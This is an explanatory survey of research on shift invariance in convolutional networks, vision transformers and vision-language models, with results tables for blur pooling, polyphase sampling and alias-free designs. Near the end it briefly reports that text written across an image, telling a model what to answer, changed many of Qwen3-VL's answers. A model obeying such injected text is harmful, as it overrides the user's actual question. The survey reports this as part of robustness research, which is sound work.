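Vasconcelos and colleagues' best 90-epoch network had an mCE of 70.0 on ImageNet-C, compared with 73.4 for Zhang's, but much of that difference probably comes from how they trained it. Their own ResNet-50 with no added blur scored 71.2, although they trained it for twice as long. In a fairer comparison, between networks trained for equal times with RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training pictures, the blurs lowered the mCE from 67.4 to 65.5. The experiments measured accuracy rather than flips, so they don't show whether selective blurring also makes predictions steadier.

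### Blurs that adapt to the picture

A fixed blur applies the same filter to a flat patch of sky as to the edge of a wing. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a blur that varies by location. A small extra layer computes a grid of weights for each position from the feature map. The weights pass through a softmax, so the result is always a weighted average. Channels also differ in how much fine detail they contain, so the method divides them into eight groups, each with its own weights.

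They compared this with Zhang's method on ResNet-101.

| Blur | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 90.6% |
| Fixed, 3 pixels wide | 78.4% | 91.6% |
| Adaptive, 3 pixels wide | 79.0% | 91.8% |
| Fixed, 5 pixels wide | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Adaptive, 5 pixels wide | 78.6% | 92.2% |

Adapting the blur added 0.6 to 0.9 points of accuracy over a fixed blur of the same width, but only 0.2 to 0.4 points of consistency. In a smaller experiment with ResNet-18, consistency was 79.1% with no blur and 78.7% with one blur chosen for the whole picture. Choosing a blur for each location raised it to 80.3%, and adding the groups raised it to 80.9%.

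The extra layers increased the number of weights in the ResNets by 2.9% to 7.8%. Running time grew more, with ResNet-101 taking 6.4 milliseconds per image instead of 4.3, nearly 50% longer.

Hossain and colleagues varied the blur by depth instead. They found that deeper feature maps contain more fine detail, so they made the blur stronger at each successive downsampling step and let training set the exact strengths. In response to Azulay and Weiss's argument about nonlinear steps, they also replaced the ReLU with a function that leaves small positive values unchanged but flattens out for large ones. If the flattening starts at 9, for example, an input of 10 becomes 9.95, and every input above about 43 becomes 18.

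They report much larger gains than Zhang or Zou and colleagues did. In ResNet-101, consistency rose from 90.0% to 94.1% and accuracy from 77.4% to 81.5%. When images were shrunk and placed on a black background, one-pixel shifts changed 8.6% of predictions instead of 19.8%. On ImageNet-P's translate sequences, the flip probability fell from 4.2% to 2.3%, compared with 3.7% for Zhang's blur. Each pass through the training data took 22.6 minutes instead of 16.3, although the network needed slightly fewer passes.

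Two details cast some doubt on these figures. The four-point gain in accuracy is several times what other blurring methods achieved with the same network. The ordinary ResNet-101 also scores a point lower in the paper's comparison of design choices (76.4%) than in its main results (77.4%), even though the settings are supposed to be the same.

The new nonlinear step doesn't remove the problem it was meant to address, either. It still sets negative values to zero, so in the example with the threshold at 5 it would give the same sums of 0 and 1 as an ordinary ReLU, as long as the flattening starts above 1. Any benefit must come from limiting large values.

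The gains from adaptive blurring also don't always carry over to other architectures. When Hossain and colleagues applied Zou's method to DenseNet-121, consistency rose by only 0.04 points, compared with 1.58 points for Zhang's fixed blur. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) lists other successors, including wavelet-based pooling and downsampling that removes high frequencies exactly. Azulay and Weiss's ideal-filter example also applies to exact removal, because the ReLUs that follow can still respond differently to the shifted samples.

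### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) compares VGG networks and ResNets on Zhang's consistency measure. VGG networks are more consistent than ordinary ResNets of similar accuracy, and blurring removes the difference. In Zhang's own results, a version of VGG16 and an ordinary ResNet-34 were both about 73.3% accurate, but consistency was 89.2% for VGG16 and 87.6% for ResNet-34. The five-weight blur raised ResNet-34's consistency to 89.5%. The 2025 paper also found that the kernels of blurred ResNets are more symmetric on average, so the blur seems to change what the other layers learn.

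*UNet-AF* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a network that sharpens blurred pictures. It starts with a version in which every layer is nearly free of aliasing, then swaps in ordinary layers one type at a time. Each swap lowered the equivariance score by about 40 decibels, and Zhang's version of max-pooling lowered it as much as ordinary max-pooling did. Zhang found in 2019 that blurring made a similar network, which drew building facades, about 5 decibels more stable.

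The two findings are compatible if a short blur removes some aliasing but still leaves far too much for a nearly alias-free network. Aliasing matters less in a classifier than in a network that outputs a picture, because small changes in a classifier's scores often leave the top class the same. Still, *Alias-Free ViT* suggests that a blur leaves much room for improvement in classifiers too. Redesigning a small transformer to avoid aliasing raised its consistency under cyclic whole-pixel shifts from 83.7% to 99.2%, with almost no change in accuracy.

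## Can a convolutional network be made exactly shift-invariant?

Blurring before downsampling makes predictions steadier but does not guarantee that they stay the same, because the nonlinear steps that follow can still respond differently to the shifted samples. Researchers have built convolutional networks that provably give the same output under every cyclic shift, in which pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. They did this by removing the downsampling, changing which values it keeps, or filtering every layer to prevent all aliasing.

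### Networks without downsampling

Azulay and Weiss trained two networks similar to AlexNet on CIFAR-10, one with downsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate. Shifting the test pictures, which were small copies on a black background, didn't change the predictions of the network without downsampling, even though it had never seen copies of those sizes in training. Its stability therefore doesn't depend on how closely a picture resembles the training set, unlike stability learned from random crops.

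The drawback is the amount of computation. Without downsampling, the last layers of a VGG network would have to compute 1,024 times as many positions. The experiment was feasible because CIFAR-10 images are small.

Removing the downsampling also makes later kernels cover less of the picture. Spacing the weights of each kernel further apart can compensate for this. If the weights are two places apart, every second output is exactly what the downsampling network would have computed, and the outputs in between are the ones it would have missed. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, consider this approach impractical for large networks because it needs too much memory and computation.

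### Adaptive polyphase sampling

Chaman and Dokmanić keep the downsampling but change which values it retains. A stride of 2 splits a row into two sets, called polyphase components, with the values at even positions (0, 2, 4 and so on) in one and the values at odd positions in the other. Ordinary downsampling always keeps the even positions. When the row shifts by one step, the two sets swap positions, so ordinary downsampling keeps the set it previously discarded.

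Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) keeps either the values at even positions or those at odd positions, whichever set has the larger norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values). The norm doesn't depend on which positions a set occupies, so APS keeps the same set before and after the shift. This table shows APS applied to the max-pooled row from Zhang's example.

| | Original row | Row shifted one step to the left |
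|---|---|---|
| Row | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Even places | 0, 1, 0, 1 (norm 1.41) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (norm 2) |
| Odd places | 1, 1, 1, 1 (norm 2) | 1, 0, 1, 0 (norm 1.41) |
| Ordinary downsampling keeps | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| APS keeps | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

A ReLU cannot undo this, because it receives the same values in both cases. In a longer row, the kept values may also shift by one position. The next layer then receives a shifted copy of the same map, so the same reasoning applies to it. Global averaging at the end removes any remaining shift.

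An image can shift in two directions, so a stride of 2 gives four sets of positions to choose from. APS computes each norm over all channels, so every channel keeps the same positions. In a ResNet, the shortcut around each block has to use the set chosen on the main path.

APS doesn't remove aliasing. In the example, the full row has a mean of 0.75, but the values APS keeps have a mean of 1 in both positions, so the error is the same each time. Chaman and Dokmanić therefore also tried applying a slight blur before APS.

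They compared these methods on ResNet-18, using cyclic shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 32 pixels on ImageNet. The networks used circular padding, which fills the space beyond each edge with pixels from the opposite edge. Both blurs in the table have five weights.

| Downsampling | CIFAR-10 consistency | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet consistency | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.88% | 91.96% | 80.39% | 64.88% |
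| Zhang's BlurPool | 98.19% | 94.28% | 87.88% | 66.85% |
| APS | 100% | 93.97% | 100% | 67.05% |
| APS with blur | 100% | 94.48% | 99.98% | 67.52% |

The figure is 99.98% rather than 100% because two sets had exactly the same norm for ten of the 50,000 photographs. Chaman and Dokmanić suggest that adding two different kinds of norm together would make such ties rarer.

The accuracy gains are less impressive than they look, because none of these networks was trained on shifted pictures. When Chaman and Dokmanić added random shifts to the CIFAR-10 training, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 94.33% accuracy and one with APS and a three-weight blur reached 94.61%. For ResNet-50, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate (94.77% against 94.39%). The difference in consistency remained: for ResNet-18, it was 97.84% for the ordinary network and 100% for the one with APS and the blur.

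Networks with APS were perfectly consistent even before training, so their stability comes from the design, not the training pictures. When the CIFAR-10 test pictures were turned upside down, consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2% with the five-weight blur and from 97.8% to 84.9% with training on shifts, but stayed at 100% with APS. All of these networks misclassified more than half of the upside-down pictures, so the APS networks gave the same wrong answer for most of them wherever the picture was.

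The guarantee also requires feature maps with an even width and height. In a row of 15 values that wraps around, positions 14 and 0 are neighbours and both are even, so a shift no longer just swaps the values at even and odd positions. Pictures 30 pixels wide produce maps with an odd width, and on these pictures APS had a consistency of 98.1%, about the same as the five-weight blur (98.0%). ImageNet's usual width of 224 pixels can be halved five times before it becomes odd. Computing the norms raised ResNet-18's running time from 8.15 to 11.88 milliseconds per picture (about 46%).

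### Learning which set to keep

Choosing the set with the largest norm is convenient, but any rule works if it picks the same set regardless of the order in which it receives the sets. When Chaman and Dokmanić kept the set with the smallest norm instead, consistency was still 100% and CIFAR-10 accuracy was almost the same (93.9% against 94.0%, averaged over nine training runs).

Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, let training determine the rule. A small network f gives each set $x_k$ a score, which a softmax turns into a probability:

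$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp f(x_k)}{\sum_j \exp f(x_j)} .$$

The layer keeps the set with the highest probability. The small network uses the same weights for every set and ends with an average over all positions, so a set's score doesn't depend on where its values are. When a shift swaps two sets, their probabilities swap too, and the layer keeps the same values as before.

An all-or-nothing choice is hard to train because a slight change in the scores usually has no effect on the output. During training, the layer therefore passes on a randomly weighted mixture of all the sets that gradually approaches a single set. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with a three-weight blur was 94.8% accurate with this randomness and 93.2% without it.

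With cyclic shifts on ImageNet, the learned rule and APS both gave ResNet-18 a consistency of 100%. The learned rule was slightly more accurate without a blur (67.39% against 67.05%) and with a two-weight blur (68.45% against 67.60%). With the adaptive blur of Zou and colleagues, the difference was only 0.09 percentage points (69.11% against 69.02%).

The learned rule is quite different from choosing the largest norm. In a trained ResNet-101, it picked the set with the largest norm only 20.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four sets. Replacing it with APS after training reduced accuracy from 78.8% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The later layers evidently depended on receiving particular sets, but Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found no pattern that explained the choices.

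Chaman and Dokmanić extended APS to networks that output images, such as medical scans, in *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021).

### Shifts of a fraction of a pixel

A camera rarely moves by a whole number of pixels. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) use the sampling theorem to define a shift by a fraction of a pixel. They fit the only smooth curve that passes through all the samples and contains no frequency too high for the pixel grid to represent, then take its values at the new positions.

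Polyphase selection fails for fractional shifts because they produce values that were in neither of the original sets. Shifting the row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 by half a step gives approximately 0.4, 1.1, 1.1, 0.4, 0.4, 1.1, 1.1, 0.4. The fast alternation in the original row disappears because it crosses zero halfway between the samples. The even and odd places now hold the same values in a different order, so APS passes on a total of 3 whichever set it picks, compared with 4 for the original row.

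Avoiding this requires removing the aliasing. For downsampling, Michaeli and colleagues use an ideal filter, which splits the feature map into waves, removes those whose frequencies are too high for the coarser grid, and adds the rest back together. Filtering the nonlinear steps is harder because the sharp corner in a ReLU creates arbitrarily high frequencies, so no grid is fine enough to represent its output exactly.

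A polynomial doesn't have this problem. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, as in $\cos^2\theta=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos 2\theta$, and a polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d. Michaeli and colleagues therefore replaced the usual nonlinear step with $a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2$, where training sets the three coefficients separately for each channel. They apply it in four steps:

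1. Interpolate the feature map onto a finer grid.
2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
3. Remove all waves too fast for the original grid.
4. Return to the original grid.

The finer grid needs at least (d + 1)/2 times as many values along each side, or 1.5 times as many for squaring (d = 2). If the original grid can represent frequencies up to 1, the finer one can represent frequencies up to 1.5, but the squared signal contains frequencies up to 2. Aliasing folds the frequencies between 1.5 and 2 back onto the range between 1 and 1.5. Step 3 then removes that range and leaves the frequencies below 1 intact.

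Michaeli and colleagues applied this to ConvNeXt. They also had to replace its normalization step, which is also nonlinear because it divides the values at each position by their own spread. Their version divides the whole layer by one number. The last three rows of this table add the changes one at a time, and all the networks use circular padding.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
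|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| ConvNeXt with APS | 82.1% | 99.998% | 93.2% |
| Polynomials, and ideal filters for downsampling | 81.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| New normalization | 80.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Finer grid for the polynomials | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |

These results support Azulay and Weiss's explanation of why blurring is not enough. With ideal filters at every downsampling step, about 3% of predictions still changed, and these changes disappeared only when the nonlinear steps were also free of aliasing.

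The complete network is 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Michaeli and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the new normalization, so exact invariance may not be the cause. The last change in the table, which made the network exactly invariant, raised accuracy slightly.

Each network was tested against an attacker who could choose the worst shift from a given set. Across 961 whole-pixel shifts, APS had an accuracy of 82.1% and the ordinary network 76.6%. On a grid of half-pixel steps, APS fell to 79.7% and the ordinary network to 73.7%. With only fractional shifts of at most one pixel, APS scored 76.3%, below the ordinary network's 77.8%. The alias-free network scored 81.0% on all three sets.

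The larger drawback is the extra computation. Training took 418 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 84 hours for the ordinary network and 93 for APS. Classifying a picture took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39. Michaeli and colleagues expect that specially written code could narrow the gap.

The guarantee for fractional shifts also assumes that the picture has no detail too fine for its pixels to capture. Lenses help by blurring the finest detail before it reaches the sensor, but the camera's nonlinear processing can then break the assumption.

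### When new content enters the picture

Both APS and the alias-free network guarantee invariance only for cyclic shifts. Moving the crop, like turning a camera, brings in new content at one edge. No network can guarantee the same answer under every such shift, because the object may leave the frame.

A one-pixel diagonal shift of the crop replaces less than 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, but this change at the edge can alter which set APS keeps. Suppose the row in the example shifts one step to the left and a new value of 1.5 enters on the right, giving 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.5. The even places still hold 1, 1, 1, 1, with a norm of 2, but the odd places now hold 1, 0, 1, 1.5, with a norm of 2.06. APS switches to the odd places, so the new value affects the output even far from the edge. How often this happens in a real network depends on how close the norms usually are.

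Chaman and Dokmanić tested non-cyclic shifts on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with zero padding, added a 3-pixel black border to each test picture and took random crops. The new content was therefore always black, which makes the test easier than one with a changing scene. For ResNet-18, consistency was 90.8% with ordinary downsampling, 95.1% with either APS or the five-weight blur, and 96.3% with both. APS alone thus lost its advantage over the blur in ResNet-18 but stayed slightly ahead in ResNet-50 (95.2% against 94.7%).

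Rojas-Gomez and colleagues used real new content from ImageNet photographs, with zero padding and random crop shifts of up to 32 pixels.

| Network and blur | Consistency, blur only | Consistency, blur and learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fixed blur | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-101, fixed blur | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-101, adaptive blur | 91.8% | 92.4% |

The learned rule improved on blurring by 0.1 to 0.6 points. It therefore left more than 7% of these pairs with different predictions, even though it removes every flip under cyclic shifts. Most of the shifts were much longer than one pixel, as in Kayhan and van Gemert's test.

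Michaeli and colleagues moved the crop by whole pixels and again measured accuracy at the worst position. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, the alias-free network scored 2.9 points higher than the ordinary network and 2 points higher than APS, even though its clean accuracy was lower. It had the highest accuracy whenever the limit was 2 pixels or more. The original ConvNeXt with zero padding did worst, which fits the earlier evidence that zero padding reveals position.

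In another test, they surrounded each picture with a black margin 8 pixels wide and moved it within the margin, including by fractions of a pixel. Their simple interpolation method doesn't meet the conditions of the guarantee, but the alias-free network still beat the others by more than 4 points on the finest grid of shifts.

Some real movements do satisfy the cyclic condition. When an object moves across a uniform background, the strip that leaves the picture looks the same as the strip that enters. Michaeli and colleagues give the example of retinal scans, which show a bright disc on black. A 360-degree camera, such as one on a self-driving car, also produces a cyclic horizontal shift when it turns.

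## Are transformers and large pretrained models steadier?

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers instead of convolutional networks, and researchers have trained some of them on billions of pictures. In measurements so far, the large models tested change their answer after a one-pixel shift at least as often as a good convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, even though their training pictures show objects in almost every position. Transformers also cut a picture into patches, which is itself a severe form of downsampling.

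### Patches and position codes

A standard vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 pixel picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. It multiplies the pixel values in each patch by a learned matrix to produce a list of numbers called a token. This is the same calculation as a convolution with a 16-pixel kernel and a stride of 16.

Zhang's row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 is a small example of the effect. Split into patches two values wide, it gives (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1). After the row shifts one step to the left, the patches are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0). A simple edge detector that subtracts the second value in each patch from the first gives 0 for every patch before the shift and −1, 1, −1, 1 after it.

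With 16-pixel patches, only one in 256 possible shifts leaves their contents unchanged. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2, a large transformer trained on unlabelled pictures, by moving a crop across photographs and plotting the probability the model gave to the correct class. The probability rose and fell in waves, which they attribute to the patches not overlapping.

The next step, attention, lets tokens exchange information. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token and stacks them into the matrices Q, K and V. It compares each query with every key, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and averages the values using those weights:

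$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V ,$$

where d is the length of a query. Nothing in this formula depends on where a token is. If the tokens change places, their outputs change places in the same way.

Attention alone therefore cannot distinguish a face from the same patches jumbled, so designers add a position code to each token, often a learned list of numbers for each place in the grid. These absolute codes break equivariance even when the picture moves by exactly one patch, because each patch then gets a different code.

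In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023), Ding, Soselia and colleagues checked which parts of several transformers preserve shifts in the image. Attention over all tokens, normalization and the small networks applied to each token separately preserve shifts by whole patches. Attention within fixed windows, which designs such as Swin use to save computation, does not preserve them, because when the tokens move by one place, some cross into another window and exchange information with different neighbours.

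Relative position codes depend only on the distance between two tokens. *Alias-Free ViT* says they preserve equivariance for whole-patch shifts, while Ding and colleagues say they don't. Part of the disagreement comes from cyclic shifts. In a row of 14 tokens, the first two are one place apart, but a cyclic shift to the left by one place sends the first token to the far end, 13 places from its old neighbour.

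In their tests, a random shift changed the top class on 13.4% of images for a small standard transformer and on 8.8% for Twins, a design with windowed attention. The small transformer's accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 75.0% under random shifts of up to 15 pixels, so most of the changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or balanced out, as some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

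Convolutional networks may be somewhat steadier than transformers of the same accuracy. The transformer XCiT-Small and the ordinary ConvNeXt that Michaeli and colleagues tested are both about 82% accurate, but under whole-pixel cyclic shifts XCiT-Small was 91.4% consistent and ConvNeXt was 94.8% consistent. This is only one pair of networks, and their training also differed.

### The 40% figure

Shifman and Weiss tested whether training on huge datasets makes up for the lack of built-in invariance. They used DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the latter trained to match images with captions on two billion pairs. According to their abstract, a realistic one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of test images in such models.

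The representation is the list of numbers, typically 512 to 2,048, that the network computes before any classification. Shifman and Weiss count a change as significant if it alters the closest match among the 1,300 pictures of the same class. For 40% of images, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts has this effect.

It is therefore not comparable with a flip probability, which concerns the top class and a single given change. The study also reports more comparable figures. Except for accuracy, each percentage below is the share of images whose prediction changed when the crop shifted by one pixel.

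| Network | Accuracy | Class, random shift | Class, worst shift | Closest picture, random shift | Closest picture, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

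For DINOv2, the figure closest to a flip probability is 2.4%, about a sixteenth of the headline figure of 37.6%. OpenCLIP's accuracy is not directly comparable with the others because it comes from a different method, a vote among similar pictures.

The closest picture could change even if the representation moved only slightly, because several of the 1,300 pictures of golf balls may be almost equally similar to the test image. The result therefore doesn't show that 40% of representations became badly wrong.

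Large-scale training did not clearly improve stability. DINOv2's predicted class changed about as often as that of ConvNeXt-L, which was trained on ImageNet with ordinary supervision, and OpenCLIP's changed about as often as ResNet-50's. These networks differ in both design and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that transformers can learn some invariance from shifted examples of 3D point sets, which have no patch grid.

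The alias-free ConvNeXt in the last row is exactly invariant only to cyclic shifts. At least one realistic one-pixel shift changed the closest picture for 10.2% of images (the abstract gives 11%). The network was still the steadiest unmodified one in the comparison on all four measures.

### Choosing the same crop each time

Shifman and Weiss's remedy, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, works on any trained network without retraining. It scores every crop of a fixed size within the picture and picks the highest-scoring one, provided it also scores higher than its eight immediate neighbours. Only that crop is passed to the network.

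When the camera turns slightly, most of the possible crops appear in both pictures, with the same pixels and therefore the same scores. The highest-scoring crop is usually among them, so the network receives identical input. The crop needn't be centred on the object as long as the choice is consistent. One of the two scoring rules multiplies the crop's pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after a division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to regions that differ from their surroundings.

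Suppose the picture is n pixels wide, the crop is k pixels wide and shifts can be up to Δ pixels. If the highest score is equally likely to fall at any position, the chance that some allowed shift changes the network's output is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^{2}.$$

In the experiments, n was 224 and k was 140, which leaves 85 possible positions in each direction. One-pixel shifts either way extend this range to 87 positions, of which 83 are available in every version of the picture. The probability that the highest-scoring crop is available in all of them is therefore (83/87)², or 91%, so an attacker can succeed on at most 9% of images. The actual success rate is lower because networks often classify two different crops the same way.

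This table shows the results with the Mexican hat filter. The last two columns again use the worst one-pixel shift.

| Network | Accuracy, before and after | Closest picture changes, before and after | Class changes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1%, 82.4% | 37.6%, 4.9% | 6.6%, 1.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3%, 65.8% | 43.0%, 5.4% | 14.6%, 2.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5%, 78.9% | 34.4%, 5.0% | 5.7%, 1.5% |
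| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3%, 72.9% | 40.8%, 5.7% | 10.2%, 2.1% |

The abstract's claim of less than 5% changes with a loss of about one point of accuracy describes the best case, and even DINOv2 lost 1.7 points. With the random filter, DINOv2 lost 1.4 points and 5.3% of closest pictures changed. The ConvNeXt networks lost about five points with either filter, a large loss for classifiers whose predictions rarely flipped to begin with.

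Much of the loss probably comes from discarding the outer part of the picture. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the method instead chooses a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel picture, since classifiers normally work on crops of that size. But this leaves 33 positions in each direction, so the formula guarantees stability for only 78% of images.

The benefit also shrinks as shifts get longer. When an attacker could choose any shift of up to 9 pixels, the method reduced class changes from 15.8% to 10.6% for DINOv2 and from 14.4% to 12.6% for ConvNeXt-L.

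For cyclic shifts, the method can also include crops that wrap around the edges. The set of possible crops is then the same however far the picture has moved, so the network's output never changes under whole-pixel shifts. DINOv2's accuracy was 83.9% with the method and 84.1% without it.

### Realigning the patch grid

Two groups independently adapted polyphase selection to transformers in 2023. Their methods select where to place the patch grid rather than which values to keep, so that the patches have the same contents before and after a cyclic shift.

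For every possible position of the patch grid, Ding and colleagues calculate the norm of the pixels at the top left corners of the patches. They then shift the picture so that the set of pixels with the largest norm lies on those corners. They align the windows in later layers the same way. They also replace position codes with a convolution that wraps around the edges, which gives each token information about its neighbours without recording its absolute position.

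This raised consistency to 100% in all three transformers tested and slightly improved accuracy, from 75.5% to 76.4% in the small standard transformer. When accuracy was measured on the worst of 30 shifts for each image, the new version scored 22.4 percentage points higher than the original.

Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, choose the grid whose tokens have the highest total energy. This takes more computation than comparing pixels, because the network must calculate the tokens for every possible grid. For windows, they compare the average energy of the tokens inside. They also measure relative positions around a circle, so two tokens on either side of the wrapped edge count as neighbours. They report 100% consistency under cyclic shifts for Swin, SwinV2, CvT and MViTv2 with this design.

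Like their convolutional predecessors, both methods guarantee stability only for whole-pixel shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* reports that XCiT-Small with polyphase selection added was 100% consistent under whole-pixel shifts but 94.0% consistent under half-pixel shifts.

### An alias-free transformer

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) handles fractional shifts by preventing aliasing throughout the network. Standard attention makes this difficult because its softmax acts on comparisons between positions, and a fractional shift changes those comparisons in ways that don't simply shift the output.

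Another form of attention avoids this by comparing features instead of positions:

$$Q\,f(K^{\top}V),$$

where f can be any function. Each entry of $K^{\top}V$ multiplies one feature's values by another's at every position and adds up the products. Take two features with the values 1, 2, 0, 3 and 2, 0, 1, 1. The products are 2, 0, 0 and 3, and their sum is 5. If both rows shift together, the products change places but still add up to 5. The same holds for fractional shifts of smooth signals.

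The matrix $f(K^{\top}V)$ therefore stays fixed when the picture moves. The layer uses this matrix to mix the columns of Q, which move with the picture, so the output moves by the same amount. XCiT was a convenient starting point because it already used this general kind of attention to save computation.

The other parts needed more changes. Filtering out aliasing before a single stride-16 step would remove almost all fine detail, so the network downsamples by the same factor using several convolutions with smaller strides, with a filter before each downsampling step. As in the alias-free ConvNeXt, the nonlinear steps run on a finer grid, and their output is then filtered. The network has no position codes; removing them from a smaller ordinary XCiT had raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%.

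The designers kept GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, although only a polynomial activation would guarantee exact invariance. In the smaller network, polynomials reduced accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%, while GELU kept consistency close to 99%.

These are the results for XCiT-Small under cyclic shifts. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every half-pixel step up to 3 pixels in each direction.

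| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Accuracy at the worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| Polyphase selection | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% |

The designers also tested more realistic movements, using crop shifts of up to 6 pixels and fractional shifts of up to one pixel made by simple interpolation. The alias-free network had the highest accuracy at the worst shift in both tests, ahead of the other two versions of XCiT-Small, CvT-13, Swin-T and the much larger ViT-Base. ViT-Base lost the most accuracy under crop shifts but did better than the ordinary XCiT, Swin and CvT under fractional shifts. Accuracy at the worst shift reflects both accuracy and stability, so a network that is more accurate on unshifted images has an advantage.

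Training the alias-free version took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the ordinary version and 98 for polyphase selection. Most of the extra time goes into the Fourier transforms that do the filtering. The alias-free version was also less accurate when trained from scratch on smaller datasets, scoring 83.4% on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, compared with 85.3% for the ordinary network. When both were first trained on ImageNet, the alias-free version scored slightly higher (85.8% against 85.6%).

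### Questions about shifted pictures

A vision-language model passes tokens from an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, to a language model that answers questions about the picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues used NaturalBench, a set of simple-looking questions that such models often get wrong, and cyclically shifted the images 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels to the left or right.

| Model | Answers changed | Images with at least one change |
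|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |

LLaVA seems the steadiest, but it shrinks every picture to 336 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide becomes a shift of about 5 pixels. The rows for GPT-4o and Gemini are based on only 560 images. Both models are now old, and nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the leading closed models of 2026.

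Not all the changed answers were near-ties. Shifting a picture of butterflies by two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from "yes" to "no" and moved its probability for the answer a long way. On another benchmark, shifts affected 31% of images with questions about counting or reading text, but only 14% of those with questions about the overall scene.

Stable answers were more often right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was correct on 79% of all questions and on 88% of those where no visual change altered its answer. Stability correlated closely with the model's confidence (0.76), so confidence provided much of the same information without any need to change the images, as Kalita and Singh found for classifiers. But Rosenfeld and colleagues used the stability of small open models to predict which of Gemini's answers were right. At 92% precision, this identified 40% of the correct answers, compared with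 21% using Gemini's own confidence.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found similar rates in a newer model. Cyclic shifts changed 6.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers to multiple-choice questions, and for 16.8% of images at least one shift changed the answer. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points because, in about 28,000 comparisons, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct.

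The study concludes that larger models are no steadier. Qwen3-VL-4B was more accurate than the 2B version (65.4% against 61.7%), but at least one alteration changed its answer on 47.6% of images, compared with 37.6% for the 2B model. Gemma-3 and LLaVA-OneVision showed the same pattern. However, one of the alterations was text written across the picture telling the model what to answer, which changed 27.0% of the 4B model's answers and 19.2% of the 2B model's. Larger models may be more likely to follow such text, so these totals are weak evidence about small shifts.

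The same caution applies to the title's claim of hidden instability. A shift moved the model's internal representation of its answer by an average of only 4% of the distance between two unrelated images, while the misleading text moved it by 78% of that distance.

### One pixel taller

Many recent vision-language models adapt their patch grid to the size of the picture, and some first divide a large picture into tiles. The number of tiles or tokens changes abruptly at certain sizes. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a one-pixel difference in height made MiniCPM-V-4.5 divide a photograph into two tiles instead of four. Its answer to a question about a number in the picture changed from the correct "24" to "1".

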